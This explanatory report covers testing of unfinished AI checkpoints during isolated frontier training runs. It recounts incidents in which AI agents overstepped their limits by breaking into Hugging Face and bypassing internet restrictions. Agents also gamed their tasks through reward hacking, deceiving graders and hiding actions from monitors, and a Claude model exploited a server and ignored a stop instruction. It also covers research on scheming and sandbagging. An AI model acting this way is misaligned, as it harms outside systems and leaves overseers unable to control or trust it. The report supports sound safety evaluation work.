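# Testing unfinished AI models during isolated frontier training runs

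## What are checkpoints, isolated training runs and outside evaluators?

Companies that train large AI models save copies of a model many times before it is finished. Each copy is called a checkpoint and can be run much like the finished model. Outside evaluators are people independent of the company who test some of these checkpoints for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour during training, while the company can still change course. Security specialists want developers to train their most capable models in isolation, on networks with no connection to the outside world, so that nobody can steal the models and the models cannot reach other people's computers. This isolation also makes it harder for outside evaluators to test checkpoints.

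### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training software adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's performance, and they hold whatever the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treated the weights as the most important thing to protect because they are the product of all the spending on a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also used an estimate that someone who already had the weights could generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) for less than half a cent. Those prices are now old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one explains why so much of the security debate is about protecting the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned that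 whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the developer's safety training.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the copy takes up two terabytes. Developers who want to resume training from it also have to save the running averages that the optimiser, the part of the software that calculates how far to move each weight, keeps for every weight. These can make the saved files several times the size. A tester needs only the weights, the code that runs them and enough chips to hold them.

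Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can recover from failures. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, some of the chips fail, and without a recent checkpoint a serious failure could force the developer to restart the run from the beginning. Checkpoints also let engineers return to an earlier state when training becomes unstable, compare the model with its version from a week before, or start two experiments from the same point. Outside testers would therefore be using something that developers already produce. Saved checkpoints also give thieves more to steal, since one from the last weeks of a run is probably worth nearly as much as the final model.

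### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

A training run, the whole process that produces a model, has two main phases. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 if *p* is 1/100. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

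A raw checkpoint from this phase mostly continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. It may contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry or software flaws, but a tester has to word the request so that the answer is the natural continuation of the text. This makes elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, harder than with a checkpoint that follows instructions.

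Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers, which teach the model to follow instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks now involve tools and run over many steps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI gives its agents (models that act through such tools) web browsers, computer-use tools and code environments for their training tasks. Graders can reward the wrong thing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described reward hacking, a pattern common at this stage, in which agents complete tasks in unintended and often risky ways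 to earn a higher reward.

Isolation matters most in this second phase. Pre-training can run on data the company has already copied to its own disks, but during reinforcement learning the model takes actions, and if it has an outside connection, it may take them on somebody else's machine.

During post-training, a model also learns to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has had no refusal training. Testers use it to find out whether a model can do a task such as writing attack software, because a model that refuses gets the same score as one that cannot do it. The helpful-only version is also the one developers would least want to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training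 AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the OpenAI models were running without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside a sandbox, a closed software environment for tests. Ordinary unfinished checkpoints can carry a similar risk. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, noted that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training (alignment is the effort to make a model act as its developers intend).

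### Air gaps and security levels

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. A firewall leaves the connection in place and relies on software to block traffic, so a wrong setting or an undiscovered flaw can let unwanted traffic through. After the Hugging Face breach, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts thought ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills, and that air-gapped test environments may become essential.

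Air gaps do fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known lines of attack, along with signals that leak from the equipment and portable devices that somebody plants on the premises. Data and software still have to be brought into the isolated network, and each transfer gives attackers a possible way in.

The protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and set five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match.

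| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who seize easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels rest on expert judgement, much of it from interviews with 32 people in government, the security industry and the AI companies. RAND presented its classes of attacker as points on a continuum. Estimates of which levels the companies have reached are even rougher. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and added that nobody states this publicly. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Nevo judges that no facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined attack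 by one of the most capable states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, wants to change that. It published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028/2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft centres on the SL5 Network, an air-gapped network on which a company would develop, train and internally use its models. The network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, more strictly isolated areas that hold the weights and every system with direct access to them, including the systems that train and run the models. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit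 on how fast data can leave, so that the weights cannot get out even if other defences fail. A web copy dated 4 June 2026 is still version 0.1, and its *Security Architecture Overview* repeats the March outline.

Importantly for testers, running a model counts as direct access to its weights, so anyone querying a checkpoint would need a machine inside the enclave to compute the answer, even if they sat elsewhere on the network. The strict rules would apply only to models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. Even SL5's promoters doubt it will arrive in time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, says that on the default path, AI systems will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

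### Isolation as companies practise it in late 2026

Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on thieves and saboteurs. They leave measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue ends their developers did not intend, to later revisions, but expect the defences against both to overlap a good deal. Companies have so far introduced isolation for a somewhat different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic cut connections because their own models had been getting out.

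OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to close a network that people still need to use. After July the company reduced the routes by which its models could reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. On 20 September a model found another way out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and OpenAI paused its frontier training. It then had teams of its own agents attack the environment. Business Standard reported that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service OpenAI had left connected, and that these gave them limited forms of internet access. But according to OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduced, the agents found no route that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. Training resumed on 1 October,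 using a cached copy of the web instead of the live web.

By 18 November OpenAI was describing stricter isolation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real one beneath it) and network perimeters that cut the entire training cluster off from the internet. This comes close to an air gap, but it is unclear whether the connections for logging and authentication survive in some form, and a perimeter that blocks traffic is still weaker than having no physical connection. OpenAI says the arrangement will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted by Engadget. Anthropic's October announcement was narrower. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company restricted live internet access across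 its internal evaluations. That rule applies to tests, so we can infer little from it about the network on which Anthropic trains its models.

Neither company appears to have claimed that it trains a frontier model behind a full air gap, and there seems to be no public report of another developer doing so, though a secret arrangement is possible. As far as is publicly known, outside testing of checkpoints behind an air gap is still only a plan, so any analysis of it has to rely on drafts and on looser kinds of isolation.

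The practical burden is one reason nobody has gone further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean putting research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), which relayed his remarks to the magazine Fortune, added that he doubted the security gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Thiergart had made a similar point about engineers and the desert a year earlier. To avoid this problem, the SL5 draft proposes that offices in a city such as San Francisco could join the closed network over encrypted links, provided they met the same physical standards as the data centre. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, so the proposal does not fully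 answer Adler's objection.

### Outside evaluators and the two kinds of test

An outside evaluator is an independent person or organisation, private or governmental, that tests a developer's models. A handful of organisations do most of this work for the leading companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, builds its own tests. One is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks), which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's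 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for national security risks. Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, measures how well models attack computer systems. Members of its staff contributed to both RAND's report and the SL5 draft.

Outside evaluators run two kinds of tests. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or ignore instructions that conflict with what it is trying to do.

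Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, as reported by The Tribune, show the difference between a model's abilities and its tendencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after a user or tester had told it to stop before submission. Submitting a form takes no skill, so the incident is evidence of the model's tendencies but not much evidence of its abilities. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a vulnerability in a script and used it to run commands on the server. That took real ability, and also a readiness to use it when nobody had asked for a break-in. A capability test that ordered the model to attack the server would have detected the ability but not the readiness to use it unasked.

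A capability test usually goes wrong because poor prompting or a refusal makes the model show less than it can do. A propensity test can go wrong because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to track how often that happens during reinforcement learning and to set thresholds that block further progress.

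## Why test a model before its training is finished?

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues set out a routine for testing during training in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). A developer would first test weaker models, from earlier runs or small experiments, and use the results to try to forecast what the planned run would produce. It would then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If a result was worrying enough, the developer would pause the run, find out where the dangerous ability or tendency came from, and change the data or the training tasks, or settle for a smaller model. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also advised companies not to promise customers a particular model by a fixed date, because a run might have to stop.

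Testing only the finished model costs less and interrupts nobody, so testing earlier is justified only if it can catch something that a final test would miss or find too late. The four possible reasons to test earlier are harm before release, theft of unfinished weights, warning signs that disappear by the end of the run, and security rules that depend on the model's current capabilities.

### Harm before release

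METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that powerful models can cause harm before they are released. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research, or copy its own weights out of the company, while engineers were still training it or using it for their own work. A test just before release would come too late to prevent these harms. Ordinary products can usually be tested shortly before sale because they mainly endanger the buyer, but METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, whose handlers have to take precautions long before there is any product. METR still wanted release tests, but asked developers to at least test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. By May 2026 it was examining unreleased models itself. Wiblin (2026) described on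 his podcast how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an "evil Claude" and looking for ways to launch a rogue copy within the company.

When METR made the argument, it had little to point to. In 2026, three episodes at OpenAI supplied some evidence.

OpenAI designed the long-horizon model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access after seeing failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions, then posted the results on a public website, as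 the task's instructions suggested. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

A checkpoint test could have revealed this beforehand only if it had let the model work for hours on a task that it could finish by forbidden means. OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks, and running them a month earlier would probably have produced the same clean result. The company concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they also need limited, closely monitored use. This is a fair argument against relying on checkpoint tests alone, but limited internal use is also a test, and it exposes the company's working systems to any harmful behaviour that the earlier tests missed.

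The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. An internal OpenAI research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, states that the company never intended to release the research model. A rule requiring outside tests only before release would therefore not have covered that model.

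Related behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to access, and tried unsuccessfully to get around the restriction. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of the misbehaviour, because agents that reached the right answer using a forbidden method still received the reward.

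A propensity evaluation of the May or June checkpoints could probably have caught this, provided it reproduced the right conditions. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. So the evaluation would have needed tasks that could not be solved honestly, plenty of time for the model to work on them, and someone to read the transcripts. A capability evaluation that only counted correct answers could have recorded a stolen solution as a success. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

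The technical report also gives a reason to doubt that a release test would have been enough. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around its task. OpenAI found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Evaluators who tested only the customer version might therefore see almost no attacks, even though the same weights behaved very differently in the barer conditions of training and internal research.

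The account of what happened in training depends on OpenAI's word. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. One more warning also might not have changed much. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late June, for example, responders traced a monitoring alert to the hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI's report adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications. Another alert in the same queue probably would not have reached them, but a test with a set threshold, and a named person who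 had to respond to the result, might have.

The model in the 20 September incident was still in training. OpenAI had given an agent a search task and a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent looked for another way out, reached a public chatbot and, after getting a reply, sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quoted OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

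A checkpoint test with a deliberately broken search tool could have shown that the agent was ready to look for a way out. Evaluators could have found the gap in the network only by running the test inside the training environment, where it would have carried the same risk as the training. Early tests also need containment, since the July break-in began in a test and OpenAI has described a test by UK AISI in which unclear limits on internet use may have contributed to a breach.

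### Theft of an unfinished model

A company can end the danger from public or internal use of a model by withdrawing it from its public service or forbidding staff to use it. As METR pointed out, these measures don't remove the risk of theft. Once the weights exist, somebody can steal them and run the model anywhere, even if the company stops the training run or never releases the model.

This is mainly an argument for guarding checkpoints. Testing cannot stop a theft, but the developer can use the results to decide which checkpoints need the most protection and which old ones to delete. If a theft happens, the developer and the government will want to know quickly what the thieves have obtained. Test results from the stolen checkpoint, or from one saved close to it, would let them answer that without having to set up an evaluation during the emergency.

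OpenAI's response to the July break-in suggests that checkpoints are hard to keep track of. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down and that they had locked down the weights. They then found another checkpoint from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations. Since a company can overlook a running checkpoint even when it is looking for one, a tester should not assume that its list of saved copies is complete.

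Testing can also increase the risk of theft. METR acknowledged that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to go after something they have not heard of. Thieves who obtained a table of results by checkpoint would know which file to take. Developers would have to guard the results almost as carefully as the weights, and every outside evaluator who saw the results could leak them.

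### Warning signs that may fade

A model could also look safer at the end of training without having become safer. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) gives this as the main reason for looking at earlier checkpoints. Apollo uses "training-run assessment" to mean an examination of the post-training process, which can cover checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions. Its argument is about scheming and is limited to models whose hidden goals stay fairly stable between sessions.

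According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it is competently covert and its reasoning is obscure. A competently covert model times its actions well and does nothing flagrant while its developers can watch it effectively. Its reasoning is obscure if they don't understand it well enough to predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. Training can make reasoning obscure by accident, even if the model isn't trying to hide it. Testers can catch a clumsy model by its behavior, and they can find evidence against a careful one in its reasoning if that reasoning is readable.

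The final checkpoint may have both the goal and the skill to conceal it, even if earlier checkpoints did not. At some point in post-training, the model may have had the goal but not yet the skill to conceal it, or it may still have been writing its reasoning plainly. A checkpoint saved then would preserve evidence that the finished model no longer provides. Apollo would look in particular for gaming of the training process (behaving well in order to score well or to avoid being changed), power-seeking and long-range goals. A rise and later fall in ordinary deception of users would be weaker evidence of competent scheming.

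The developer's own repairs could make the signs disappear. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning, add training examples in which the reasoning looks better, and continue the run. Each repair may be sensible on its own, but Apollo argues that after enough of them the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model directly to write harmless-looking reasoning. Someone who tests only the final checkpoint then cannot tell whether the goal is gone or the model has just stopped mentioning it.

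The argument is logically valid, but nobody knows how often its assumptions hold. It requires a model to develop the goal before the ability to hide it, or at least while people can still read the model's reasoning. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. It accepts that scheming could emerge in a way that nobody can detect at any stage, in which case saved checkpoints would not help. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary development, so even evaluators with perfect access would have no proven test for one. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the conclusion.

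Apollo replies that the practice would be worth establishing even if the scenario were merely plausible. This is persuasive when an early test is easy to run, as when a developer runs an outsider's tests on its own checkpoints, but less so when every test requires bringing people and code across an isolation boundary.

In the training runs behind the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, misbehaviour grew as training went on, so later checkpoints would probably have shown it more clearly than early ones. OpenAI found that the models wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the automated graders, and it saw little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The company failed to notice this reward hacking in time, which is a good reason to test early, but a different one from Apollo's, which is that signs of misbehaviour may fade as training continues.

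The September incident is closer to what Apollo fears. OpenAI abandoned that model "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". The company also plans to extend reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour across its reinforcement learning. Such penalties may remove a bad tendency, or may teach a model to show it less. One way to find out would be to compare checkpoints from before and after the penalties, which a developer cannot do if it keeps or tests only the final weights.

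### Deciding how much protection the weights need

The strictest security is expensive and slows research, so developers do not want to apply it to every model. The SL5 draft ties security to capability thresholds, and Shevlane and colleagues likewise wanted test results to determine how tightly a company guards its weights. But a model can cross a threshold in the middle of a run. Suppose a model becomes able to break into well-defended networks in week seven of a twelve-week run. If the developer tests only at the end, the weights will have had too little protection for five weeks. With weekly tests, the developer would notice within a week.

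A developer can detect a dangerous ability faster than it can upgrade its security. The SL5 Task Force hopes a company could adopt its standard in six months, but even that is longer than many training runs. A developer that learns in week seven that it needs SL5 can either pause for months or continue with protection it knows is inadequate. Tests during training therefore need a safety margin between the result that triggers action and the level of ability considered dangerous. For the largest step up in security, even a generous margin may not leave enough time within a single run. The developer would then have to forecast the model's abilities from earlier models, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed, and have the protection ready before the run starts. METR likewise put securing the weights before building something more powerful.

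OpenAI made this kind of decision before release in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it expanded monitoring and safety checks. It also delayed its largest planned run until it had completed smaller-scale training and evaluations. tbreak, relaying the BBC, reported that the pause followed both the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. If the evidence about Astra had come only from a final test, OpenAI would have had much less training left to pause or delay.

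Tests of hacking ability also matter because the model itself may try to break out of its isolated environment. A boundary that contains one checkpoint may not contain a more capable one from a month later, so the developer has to know roughly how good the model has become at hacking to judge whether the boundary is adequate.

### What an air gap would change

Most pre-training checkpoints are never run, so they are only files, and even a running one can do little if it has no tools and only continues text. This is the simplest objection to testing unfinished models, and it is a good reason to concentrate tests on post-training, where reinforcement learning routinely gives models tools. But the objection does not apply to theft, since thieves can run a stolen checkpoint with their own tools.

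A developer that could run only one capability evaluation should probably test the last checkpoint, because the finished model is usually the most capable. But the result would come after the developer had stored and used the weights for weeks. Testing only finished models would also miss those that never become a product, such as the research model that led the July break-in. And a model's tendencies do not necessarily grow with its ability. Further training may make it more obedient or more deceptive, and a test at the end cannot show which way it was changing.

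The most serious objection to early testing is that isolation already limits what a dangerous checkpoint can reach, so perhaps nobody needs to know how dangerous it is until release. OpenAI reasoned similarly before 20 September, and its agents later found flaws in that isolation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. However, these were failures of software controls on systems that still had outside connections, so they are much weaker evidence about a network with no physical link to the outside.

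If an air gap did work, METR's first reason would be much weaker, because a model in training could no longer attack another company's servers. It could still damage the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they took administrator control of parts of the company's research infrastructure. It could also insert flaws into code or training data that staff later moved out of the isolated network through approved channels. Employees could still misuse the model, though it would be harder for them to get large amounts of its output out of the building.

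Isolation would largely remove theft as a separate reason to test early, except for theft by insiders or by other means that a strong physical perimeter fails to stop. A developer that trained behind the strictest protection from the start also wouldn't need to decide during the run whether to tighten security. It would still need to know whether the weights could safely move to the less protected servers that run a public product, but it could find that out with a test near the end. Developers that start on an ordinary network and plan to move behind an air gap when the model becomes dangerous would still need early tests to decide when to move.

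Apollo's reason is the only one that applies just as strongly when a model is trained behind an air gap. An air gap limits what the model can reach, but it doesn't affect whether training teaches the model to hide a goal. If it does, the model would still have that goal when it was released. Apollo's reason also has the least evidence behind it. For a developer with a working air gap, the case for early outside tests therefore depends heavily on how seriously it takes scheming and how much it worries about damage within its own organization.

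## What can a test of an unfinished model show?

A test of a checkpoint measures how one set of weights performs with particular prompts, tools and limits. Developers and governments usually want to know what the model could do for someone who worked hard to draw out its abilities, and what it will be able to do after a few more weeks of training. An unfinished model tends to score below both of these levels. A high score is easy to act on because the checkpoint has done the task, but testers can conclude little from a low score until they can estimate how far it understates the model's abilities.

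### Why an unfinished model scores too low

A pre-training checkpoint tends to continue a question instead of answering it. The remedy that needs the fewest resources is a few-shot prompt, in which the tester puts a handful of solved examples before the real question and the model continues the pattern. This takes some staff time and a little extra computation per question. It works well for short questions with short answers, but poorly for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of commands, because a handful of examples cannot cover what the model will run into.

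The learning rate, which sets how far the training software moves the weights at each step, may also still be high when the checkpoint is saved. Developers often keep it high for most of pre-training and lower it near the end, which lets the weights settle and usually improves the model quickly. Testers can get much of that improvement early by copying the checkpoint and training the copy at a falling rate. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with small models that using about 10% of the training tokens for this phase was enough. For a checkpoint halfway through a 90-day run, that would take the whole cluster about five days, or a smaller cluster proportionally longer.

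The largest shortfall probably comes from missing reinforcement learning. A checkpoint without it has had little practice at using tools, noticing its own mistakes or working on one task for hours. A short fine-tune, or further training on examples of the task, can teach the model the right format and some basic habits. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the cost of fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original training cost. But it does not replace weeks of practice. To get a closer preview, the developer has to put a copy of the checkpoint through a shortened version of all of post-training, which takes days or weeks and needs the company's training tasks, graders and engineers. Even then, the preview may underestimate the final model, since the final run will use more practice and perhaps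 better tasks.

Weak scaffolds and tight limits hold down the scores of finished models too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), UK AISI explains that it uses a simple scaffold and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tasks so that it can compare models over the years. It accepts that this understates what they can do. A better scaffold takes engineering time and a higher limit takes computing power, but neither changes the weights.

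Every remedy that involves training makes propensity evaluations harder to interpret, because the extra training may add or remove tendencies. A fine-tuned copy might lie to its user when the original would not have. This is less of a problem for capability evaluations, since if a fine-tuned copy writes a working exploit, the original weights were at least close to being able to do so. To learn about tendencies, testers should run the unmodified checkpoint as well as any branched copy.

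Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. If testers develop their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, they measure how well the prompts fit those tasks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual precaution of keeping one set of tasks for developing prompts and scaffolds and another for the test.

### How large the elicitation gap can be

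The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do. Davidson and colleagues measured gains from better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning by estimating how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a larger model. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. They mostly compared results on particular benchmarks with and without a technique, so the gap should be smaller for a tester who already uses the standard techniques. The models also dated from 2023 or earlier. Still, these figures suggest that a careless test can underestimate a model by as much as a generation.

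UK AISI's recent results show the effect of a token limit. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its larger cyber ranges and expects that performance would still improve with more, especially for recent models.

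How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separated misuse by people from harm that a model causes on its own. For misuse, testers only have to do better than the likely attackers, and the developer can help by giving them more access than any customer gets, such as a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. A test meant to cover theft has to include fine-tuning, because a thief with the weights could do it too. For a model acting alone, there is no human attacker to outdo, so testers have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart thought it unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done so.

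A model might hold back on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning helps somewhat. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. However, these models had learned a simple rule about when to perform badly and were not trying to resist the fine-tuning. The method also requires good demonstrations, which are hard to write for a task that no human can do.

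### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

Regular tests of checkpoints can warn of a new ability only if it develops gradually enough for one test to detect early signs of what the next would find. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that abilities always develop this way. They collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

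Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a jump in the score. When Schaeffer and his colleagues switched to measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

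This is a good argument for partial credit in checkpoint tests, but it is less reassuring about danger. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. If a model had only one try at each step, a 90% success rate per step would give it a 3% chance of finishing, and a 98% rate would give it a 52% chance. Real attempts are more forgiving, because the model can often retry a step. But the harm to a company depends on whether its network falls, so a gradual improvement in the model can still produce a sudden change in the harm it can do. A tester who counts completed steps will see that change coming sooner than one who counts only finished attacks.

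Later work has tried to use early results to predict later ones. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could use small fine-tuned models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is useful for checkpoint testing because the short fine-tune that reduces the elicitation gap also gives some warning of later abilities. However, the tasks were standard benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics.

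Two papers from 2025 reached different results on how predictable a model's task scores are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from models' training results and found that a simple, regular relation fitted only 39% of the cases. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training runs and predicted how performance would develop in a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). However, they predicted scores on held-out tasks of the kind the model was practising, while a tester looking for dangerous abilities often cares about skills that nobody set out to train.

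A developer can therefore sensibly extrapolate from one checkpoint to the next for an ability it has tracked through several models, but the evidence for forecasting one that has only just begun to show up in tests is poor. Barnett and Thiergart went further and argued that nobody could robustly justify assuming that warning signs would appear before the dangerous ability, since the same underlying improvement might produce both at once.

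### Measured differences between checkpoints

#### Hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders have at least once tested two checkpoints of the same frontier model on the same task. In 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack range called "The Last Ones". AISI reported that the first checkpoint it received finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier AI can do, even without a new release.

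The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence by itself that the later checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded in total, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample, though each attempt is expensive. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so we can't infer from either figure how the model would do against a well-defended company.

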